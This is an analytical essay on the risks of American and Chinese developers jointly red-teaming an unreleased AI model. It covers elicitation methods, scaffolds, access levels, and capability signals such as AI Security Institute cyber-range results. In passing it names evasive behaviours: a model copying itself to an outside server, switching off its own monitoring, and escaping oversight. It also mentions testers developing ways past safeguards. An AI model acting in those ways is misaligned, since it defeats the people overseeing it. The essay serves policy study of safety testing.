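# What rival testers could learn from red-teaming an unreleased AI model across borders

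## What a joint safety test puts in the testers' hands

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it show dangerous abilities or break its safety rules, so that its developer can find and fix the faults. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The models tested are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They can now also run code, search the web and work through long tasks with software tools. Developers red-team a model before release, using their own staff and often outsiders, because a fault does less damage while nobody else can use the model.

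In a joint safety test between American and Chinese developers, the host developer, meaning the company whose model is under test, would open an unreleased model to testers from the rival country. The case for doing this is that AI systems built in one country can do damage in another, so rivals may need each other's help to manage the risk, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper also cites a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An AI test doesn't separate the safety measure from the dangerous technology so cleanly,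 because the visiting testers work on the model itself and try to draw out the most dangerous things it can do.

### The stages of a test

The two sides first agree which version of the model to test, for which dangers, over what dates, and who may publish what. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brief on what Americans and Chinese can safely discuss, sorts the dangers into offensive and evasive capabilities. Offensive capabilities include knowing how to build a bioweapon. Evasive ones would help a model escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. The visitors then hold a test plan that lists what worries the host and may include thresholds, the scores at which the host would delay release or add protections.

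Next the host sets up accounts for the visitors and explains how long an input the model accepts, which tools it can use and how many requests they may send. These details are themselves useful to a rival. Unreleased models also change from week to week, and if the host swaps in a newer version during the test, the visitors can see how fast the model is improving.

Testers also have to do elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. When a model fails a task, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may have asked badly. Guest and Williams note that evaluators often reword prompts or train a model further to make it more likely to show the capability in question. Testers also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan and retry. This work produces prompts, scaffold code and a record of what failed and what worked.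 The visitors wrote most of this material, so the host can hardly ask for it back, but they now know which parts work on a strong model they did not build.

Once the method is settled, the testers run the tasks, usually many times each, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, answers and actions, along with incidental data such as how long each answer took.

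A program can score some tasks, for example by checking whether a break-in worked. For other tasks, a human expert or a second model has to read the transcript and mark it. Scoring produces success rates and notes on where the model went wrong. The notes are often more useful than the rates to anyone who wants to build a better model.

The final step is the report. A finding, meaning anything a test produces that can be passed on, may appear in it as a score, a description of a fault, a method for reproducing the fault, or a set of transcripts. A finding's fidelity is how much detail reaches the other side. The host needs high fidelity to repair anything, but it already has the records because the model ran on its own machines. It is harder to control what the visiting testers learn, since after three weeks of work they may remember details that the company removes from the report.

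### How far the testers can reach

The information visiting testers collect depends on how much access to the model the host gives them. At the lowest access level, they send prompts and get text replies, much as a paying customer does.

At the next level of access, the host also returns token probabilities. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it might write. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Testers want these probabilities because some faults are rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read its text needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer once. A tester with the probabilities can compute the rate from a single pass through the model, but only for that exact wording, and a harmful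 answer can usually be worded in many ways.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It can be the most valuable material testers receive for safety work, since it may show that a model noticed it was in a test, or considered breaking a rule and decided against it. Many developers hide traces or show only a summary, partly because traces also show how a strong model solves hard problems.

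A version without safeguards gives testers more. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous text. Without these, a test measures what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do, so it is a better guide to the damage if somebody later finds a way past the safeguards. The rival's staff also have, for the length of the test, a working tool for the things the safeguards exist to prevent.

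With fine-tuning access, the testers can train the model further on examples of their choosing while the host keeps it on its own servers. This lets them check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting missed. The highest level of access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run a copy of the model. Anyone who holds them can repeat every test, switch off every safeguard and keep the model for good. Guest and Williams call an arrangement "structured access" if it lets people use a system for particular tasks without getting its weights or source code, and every level below access to the weights fits that description.

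The order is rough, since a host can mix levels, for example by offering a version without safeguards that returns only text. Risk also rises unevenly along the scale. The step from fine-tuning to weights is the only one a host cannot undo by closing an account.

### Two kinds of harm and four risks

Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of harm that can follow when rivals talk about AI safety. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure, or capability disclosure for short, is the spread of information about how capable a country's or developer's existing systems are, against the wishes of the government concerned.

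They wrote about unofficial dialogues, where people only talk, and a joint test involves much closer contact. Some of what they call unintended is the purpose of a joint test, because a host that invites a rival to measure its model has chosen to let the rival learn the score. "Unintended" then applies to what the visitors learn beyond what the host agreed to show.

Guest and Williams give three security reasons why it matters if a rival learns only how good a model is. A rival who knows of a strength can prepare against it or compete elsewhere, one who knows of a weakness can target it, and one who is less uncertain about what it faces may act more boldly. Guest and Williams think disclosure might also speed up the race to build stronger systems, but they are much less sure of this. Formal models of such races give different results. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous,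 while in a later one this happens only where a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Disclosure can also reduce tensions, and governments have sometimes revealed their capabilities for that reason.

Bucknall and colleagues divide the problem differently, into four risks. Joint safety work could advance the global frontier, making AI more capable everywhere as a side effect. It could help one side more than the other, so that a laggard gains on a leader. It could expose other sensitive information, meaning secrets about strategic technology other than AI. For example, a serious study of whether a model could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it could give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a shared system. The risk of exposing secrets applies to the visitors as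 well as the host, because the host reads any questions they bring about pathogens or computer intrusion.

The two schemes only partly overlap. Proliferation covers most of the first two risks, but capability disclosure has no obvious place among the four. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, but this is a large omission for a joint test, whose purpose is to measure what a model can do.

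They then rate four areas of possible cooperation against the four risks. Verification means methods for checking an existing claim about a system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed written procedures, infrastructure is shared software and computing, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do, including red-teaming.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival differentially | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
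|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Cooperating on evaluations, then, is harder for rivals than cooperating on verification or protocols, and about as hard as cooperating on infrastructure. The ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and none is above "moderate". Bucknall and colleagues add that rivals need not avoid the harder areas. But the evaluations row ranges from writing a benchmark together to testing each other's models, and a joint test of an unreleased model is at the far end of that range. The researchers say joint testing creates more opportunity for harm than sharing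 test methods, because it gives a rival access to a model, though they think such harm is unlikely to go wholly unnoticed.

### Where contact between the two countries stands

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because it was staffed by generalist diplomats and officials without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. A new dialogue came out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. In September, after Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

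The planned US-China AI incident channel is more like a hotline than a laboratory. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be one likely reason to use it. He adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation.

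Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Xi spoke about better communication to guard against safety risks and about keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

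No American and Chinese developers are publicly known to have tested each other's unreleased models or agreed to do so. The nearest thing is a proposal in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Its October opinion piece, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, suggests that the two countries start with shared arrangements for reporting incidents and for testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions. Asia Society says technical evaluation channels between expert bodies might emerge over one to two years.

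Joint testing faces several obstacles. Neither government has an evaluator with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Asia Society reports that Washington used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, fearing that they would get past the model's safeguards. A visiting Chinese red team would need an exemption from any such rule. American complaints that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones make the subject even more sensitive.

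Commercial rivalry alone can be enough to stop a test. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. Both companies are American, and the models they discussed were already available to the public. American and British government institutes have tested unreleased models together, but their countries are allies.

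### An invented test

There is no real joint test to take figures from, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the visiting testers give an unreleased model 400 tasks and let it attempt each one 10 times. Each attempt lasts 50 turns, where a turn is one exchange in which the model writes or does something and gets a response, and each turn takes 1,000 tokens. The test would produce 4,000 transcripts containing 200,000 exchanges and 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million English words, the length of 1,500 fair-sized novels. The same results could also be summarized as 400 success rates, one for each task, or as a single average.

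Ten attempts per task is a modest number. A fault that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of being missed in ten. With a hundred attempts, that chance falls to about 37 per cent, but the transcripts grow to 2 billion tokens.

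## Elicitation methods: how testing know-how becomes capability know-how

A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. Running a hundred attempts per task helps little if the test setup is poor. For example, if the testers' software keeps deleting the record of what the model has already tried, a model that could break into a server may fail all hundred times, and the testers will report that it can't do it.

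Attackers will put effort into elicitation too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that testers who skip elicitation may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. The techniques it lists are better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and setups in which copies of a model criticize each other's work. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

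AISI also says that these techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed gains this way, as equivalent training compute, in 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then. Measurements from 2026 are narrower. They give the number of points that one change adds on one test, which ranges from zero to about eighty.

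Little of this work applies only to dangerous capabilities, which is a problem for the host. A method that gets a model to do its best at hacking will often also improve its ordinary programming, a skill any rival company would like to sell.

### Prompts

Bucknall and colleagues regard elicitation techniques as particularly sensitive for rivals to share. They give the example of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved the models' results on many tasks. Evaluators found the phrase useful, and some developers now put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

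Visiting testers can easily copy a host's prompts, even long ones. One prompt might tell a model to refine its last answer or try a substantially different approach, and another might tell it how many tokens it has left. Finding out which of fifty wordings makes a difference takes far more work, and a visitor who reads the host's prompts can skip that work.

The example also shows how quickly such an advantage can fade. Researchers published the phrase, so every developer had it at about the same time. Developers now train models to reason at length without being asked, so the phrase probably adds little for them.

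### Scaffolds and tools

The largest recent gain from a scaffold is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

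With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" scaffold instead uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model as it works. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. ARC Prize's testers could not read the preserved reasoning.

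The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, so the fairer comparison is along each row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

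TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, still beat the standard scaffold's best score by 34 points. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) On the games that both scaffolds solved, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster.

OpenAI had found the same weakness in July, with an older model. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score for its own model,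 but ARC Prize's later result points the same way.

The choice of scaffold can affect a model's score more than all the reasoning settings combined, at least when the alternative scaffold removes something the developer trained the model to use. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A safety tester needs the higher score because an attacker would turn on the provider's features.

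Other comparisons found much less. METR, an American non-profit, measures time horizons: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. The comparison involved resampling the results at random many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The test covered two models, and METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough.

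*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, for the same model, changing the scaffold moved the share of coding tasks solved by no more than 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

These results suggest that a scaffold matters a lot if it deprives the model of its memory, and much less once the basics are in place. Testers who saw a host's well-made scaffold might therefore learn more about saving money than about raising scores, which could still matter a lot to a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips. They would also learn what the host trains its models to rely on. In OpenAI's case, this was carrying reasoning forward and working from summaries, which a rival could train its own models to do.

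Testers can also learn from watching a model use tools. ARC Prize tried Astra with a third scaffold that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a pathfinding program, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and then wrote another program to check its predictions against the results. A tester who watched this would have a worked example, written by the rival's best model, of how to break down such a problem.

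### Many attempts, and choosing between them

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran the most careful of these experiments. They tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with one shared scaffold. They raised the token budget for each run to between 5 and 30 million, used compaction, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved.

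| Benchmark | Subject | Budget per run, usual → raised (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submission (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 |
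| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the set had only 12 problems and the gain varied by about 11 points either way. Larger budgets bring only small gains in software, partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent for software tasks, but measures it from a starting point of 1 million tokens.

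Making many attempts helps only someone who can tell which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even in runs where the model got no feedback. When they scored those runs by the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks. The fall was steepest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A small pilot suggested that having a second model choose the best answer could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

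The selector is probably the part most worth copying. Any company can pay for more attempts, and the test's answer key is no use outside the test. But a program that reliably picks the right answer out of twenty would improve a commercial product, where no answer key exists.

Larger budgets matter more in hacking tests. AISI estimates a model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of cyber task it completes four times out of five. For the strongest recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens per task lifted that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with Irregular, a security company, in which models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10. The researchers could not separate how much of the gain came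 from the scaffold and how much from the model, but newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. A small budget therefore makes the newest model, which a joint test would examine, look safer than it is.

### Fine-tuning

Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor METR, in its scaffold comparison, tried further training, and AISI does not include it in its list of techniques. Guest and Williams mention it but don't give a figure for how much it adds. The argument about what it could teach rival testers therefore has to rest on how the method works.

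To fine-tune a model for a test, the testers need either examples of the task done well or automatically scored tasks that can reward the model for success. They also have to decide how much to train and when to stop. These examples, tasks and training decisions can work on another model with fewer changes than a scaffold fitted to one model's behavior. If a few hundred examples bring out an ability that prompting missed, the visitors learn that the model already had most of the ability, and they know which examples to try on models at home.

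Here the host gains more than the visitors do, though, because the visitors have to upload their training examples to its servers. A team that spent a year collecting expert demonstrations would be giving them to a competitor.

### What the host learns from its visitors

Hosts disclose their methods so that outsiders can test a model well. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on the model's reasoning traces and on what OpenAI told METR about expected capabilities, pressures in training and elicitation. Without such help, outsiders may spend most of their time rediscovering what the host already knows. If the testers work for a competitor, the same briefing gives that competitor a summary of the host's methods.

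The host's logs record the visitors' methods in return, in great detail. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from AISI's own safety tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. AISI's researchers found refusals, faulty tools and mistakes typical of particular models. A host's engineers could use the same kind of records to study the testers, and from enough prompts, tool calls and retries they could work out most of a private scaffold. They would not see the scoring code, or how the visitors choose between answers, if those run on the visitors' own machines.

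In the ARC-AGI-3 episode, a host did something like this with a public scaffold. OpenAI examined how ARC Prize ran its tests, diagnosed two faults and published a remedy. As a result, ARC Prize improved its measurements by reporting results from both kinds of scaffold. In a joint test between rivals, the host could just as easily keep the diagnosis to itself.

Methods for defeating safeguards also move in both directions. A method that visitors develop on the host's model may also work on their own company's products, or on models that neither side was testing. Their company therefore has good reason to want the method so it can fix its products, but the host may reasonably worry about anyone who takes it home.

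### Testing for an ability and building it

Guest and Williams think Americans and Chinese can more safely share technical details of tests for evasive abilities than for offensive ones. Since testers often strengthen an ability to measure it, sharing a test for bioweapons knowledge could teach a rival how to bring that knowledge out. They find it harder to imagine a rival using a model's ability to escape all human oversight against another country, since the rival would lose control of the model too. A country may also prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive abilities, because rivals will find it harder to plan around abilities they can't measure well.

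The distinction is hard to maintain when the same scaffold serves both kinds of test. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold for mathematics, medicine and programming, and got their hacking results from runs with a nearly identical protocol. A scaffold that keeps a model working steadily for 50 million tokens will help the model copy itself to an outside server as readily as it will help the model attack one. The two tasks also overlap, since a model may have to break into a server it has no right to use before it can copy itself there.

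Guest and Williams recognize part of this problem. They say that methods like METR's tests of whether AI systems can replicate on their own might help anyone design better agents, including developers who care little about safety. This is a large concession, because better agents would also be better at offensive tasks.

The distinction between offensive and evasive capabilities applies only to the content of a test: its tasks, expert hints, marking scheme and any training examples. A biology test contains knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, while a test of whether a model switches off its own monitoring contains little that a rival would want to use. The scaffold, the budget and the method of choosing answers are neither offensive nor evasive, and the risk of sharing them depends on whether the other side already has something as good.

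Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that in some areas there is a "fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. He still thinks that sharing approaches to testing, including for the discovery of new pathogens and evasion of human control, could be one of the most valuable results of talks between the two countries. He favours methods that add far more safety than capability. If something would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he says, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

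That rule works well for a technique that changes the model, such as a better way of training it to refuse. It is hard to apply to elicitation, which makes a measurement more accurate but improves safety only if the developer later acts on the result. The gain in ability is immediate. When a compaction method adds 12 points to a hacking score, there is no obvious safety percentage to compare with that gain, and the two companies would surely disagree about what it should be. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing testing in broader terms.

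The line between testing a model and improving it can be thinner than he suggests. Developers improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and a test with automatic scoring supplies both the tasks and the reward. Bucknall and colleagues make the milder point that a numerical test for a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Their worry applies even if the testers share no elicitation method.

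### What is already public

Still, much elicitation know-how is free to download. Inspect, AISI's open software for running evaluations, includes ready-made scaffolds and a default compaction method, which McFadyen and colleagues used. METR ran Claude Code and Codex through existing Inspect add-ons, with minor changes. AISI has also released a toolkit for running agents in sealed environments and RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to METR's analysis code and raw data.

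Bucknall and colleagues accept much of this. They think that cooperating on general evaluation software would probably avoid the risk of sharing elicitation techniques. AISI goes further and wants shared elicitation practices across the safety, security "and broader capabilities communities", so it expects people who build models to use them too. Watching an American host use compaction and large budgets would teach a Chinese developer with a strong engineering team almost nothing that AISI has not already published.

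Much of the rest is tuned to one model, and AISI's remark about poor transfer suggests that it would be less useful on the testers' own models. METR saw early signs of this when Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with the simpler of METR's two scaffolds and GPT-5 with the more elaborate one. A host's notes on handling its own unreleased model may help a rival only if the rival's model behaves similarly.

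AISI's researchers write up negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. A competitor who learned that thirty plausible ideas had failed could save weeks of work.

The most valuable private material is probably the expert content and the fine-tuning data. Inspect can run a test of virology skills, but it doesn't include a virologist's account of where beginners go wrong or a thousand marked examples of work done properly. Specialists took a long time to produce that material, and unlike a scaffold fitted to one model, it would be useful to anyone training another.

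## Evidence of capability: what a score, a threshold or a test agenda reveals

Even if visiting testers take home no prompts, scripts or training examples, they could still learn how capable the host's model is, which their own country wants to know. They can learn this from test scores, the safety thresholds the model has crossed, the tests the host asks for, and how carefully the host guards the model. Some of these signs are much more reliable than others.

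### Three successes in ten attempts

A score is the most direct sign of capability. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished the test.

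Ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers went on for ever. Call that rate *p*. In a batch of ten attempts, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), and about 95 per cent of the time it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. The true rates that fit the result are those for which 0.3 falls inside that range. The limits are the solutions of

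(0.3 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10

which are about 0.11 and 0.60. So the 95 per cent interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent, and a more cautious method makes it 7 to 65.

A rival hardly needs to know the rate more precisely than that. If an attacker can retry freely, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes 26 attempts at a true rate of 11 per cent and 4 attempts at 60 per cent. The lower rate requires a larger budget, but a government could manage either number of attempts. The most important finding is that the model can do it at all. If the model had failed ten times out of ten, the rival would have learned much less, because a model with a true rate of 25 per cent still has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

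The rate matters more in a real attack. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A company with a security team might block further attempts after the first one failed.

Published averages can also reveal more than they seem to. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's overall average. The new model's advantage therefore came mainly from the three runs it completed.

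By December, the same kind of evidence was much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The arithmetic used above puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate at 76 per cent or more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A rival can therefore see that the attack works and how much cheaper it became from one version to the next.

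### Thresholds, agendas and tighter security

Some developers publish frameworks that define capability thresholds and set out what they will do when a model reaches one. A rival who learns that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore look up roughly what it can do, but not how far past the threshold it is. Developers may also treat a threshold as crossed because they can't rule it out, in which case the rival has learned as much about the host's caution as about its model.

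The tests a host asks for are weaker evidence, but they arrive before any test has run. Guest and Williams point out that if a developer starts red-teaming for a particular danger, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models could plausibly pose that danger. How much they should conclude depends on how unusual the test is. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the host's model could help design a pathogen. The visitor also thinks that a developer with such a model would ask for a pathogen test 90 per cent of the time, and a developer without one 30 per cent of the time. When the request comes, the visitor's estimate should rise to

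(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 per cent.

These numbers are invented. If every developer asked for the same tests whatever its model could do, the request would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. A fixed list of tests therefore protects the host, but both sides spend time on some tests that neither needs.

The difficulty of a test is also a clue to a model's capability. In April, AISI wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and that it would build defended ones. In a joint test, a host that asked for a network with live defenders would reveal that its model already beats undefended ones. Visiting testers can also reveal how capable their own models are. Some advice about testing is useful only for models above a certain level, so, as Guest and Williams note, anyone who offers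 it implies that they have such a model.

A sudden tightening of security is the hardest sign to interpret. Guest and Williams say that a developer that quickly steps up its precautions may seem to believe its systems have become much more dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's plan for moving from one of its safety levels to the next, which included stricter protection of the weights, limits on what each employee could know, and controls on internal use. Outsiders would struggle to see most of these changes, but a team that visited every six months might notice that fewer engineers could answer its questions. A break-in, a new law or a new head of security could also prompt a developer to tighten security, so a sensible rival wouldn't rely on this sign alone.

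### What becomes public on release

Some of this information would have come out anyway. Once a host releases its model, anyone who pays for access can measure how well it does on ordinary tasks. Other information becomes public only if somebody publishes it.

| What visitors could learn | What happens to it after release |
|---|---|
| Scores on ordinary tasks | Public as soon as customers run their own tests |
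| Scores with safeguards off | Secret unless the host or an institute publishes them, or the host releases the weights |
| Best score with the host's own setup | Partly public, if the host sells that setup |
| Progress between unreleased versions | Usually secret |
| Abilities of a model the host decides not to release | Secret |

Government institutes already publish much of this. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so a rival can read for free how well two leading American models attack a network without them. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gave results for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, including success rates, with 95 per cent intervals, on a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

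Some hosts would therefore give away more than others in a joint test. A Chinese company that releases its weights can't keep the results of testing without safeguards secret for long, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Visitors mainly gain a head start. An American company that keeps its weights private gives them a head start and also lets them try the model without safeguards on tasks they choose. For example, Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A visiting team could measure that and keep the answer to itself.

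Seeing a model before release could be very useful to a rival. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model seen three months before release would be able to handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best models already on sale can. The rival could use that time to patch its own networks, warn its government, change its training plans or bring forward a product launch. The advantage would be temporary. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports an estimate, which it credits to AISI, that open-weight models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027.

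Early knowledge of a model's capabilities is most useful when those capabilities are unexpected. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range the first time AISI used it. A foreign competitor probably can't predict capabilities any better than an institute that regularly tests models before release, so hearing "it solved the range" from a returning tester could be enough to change that competitor's plans.

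### Harm, reassurance and bluff

Guest and Williams worry that disclosure helps rivals prepare countermeasures, target weaknesses and act more boldly. They give the example of a country known to be far ahead in defending networks with AI, whose rivals might respond by spending more on sophisticated attacks or choosing strategies that avoid networks altogether. Joint tests would sometimes produce this kind of knowledge, but countermeasures are not always bad for the world. If Chinese testers find that an American model can break into a common type of server, and Chinese companies then fix those servers, criminals have fewer targets. The American government loses something only if it had hoped to break in the same way.

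A rival's knowledge of a model's weakness can go out of date within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Weaknesses in the systems built around models, such as power-grid software that an attacker can fool, probably last longer.

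The risk that testing will encourage bolder action is harder to dismiss, since a government that learns how little the other side's AI can do may lose its reason for caution.

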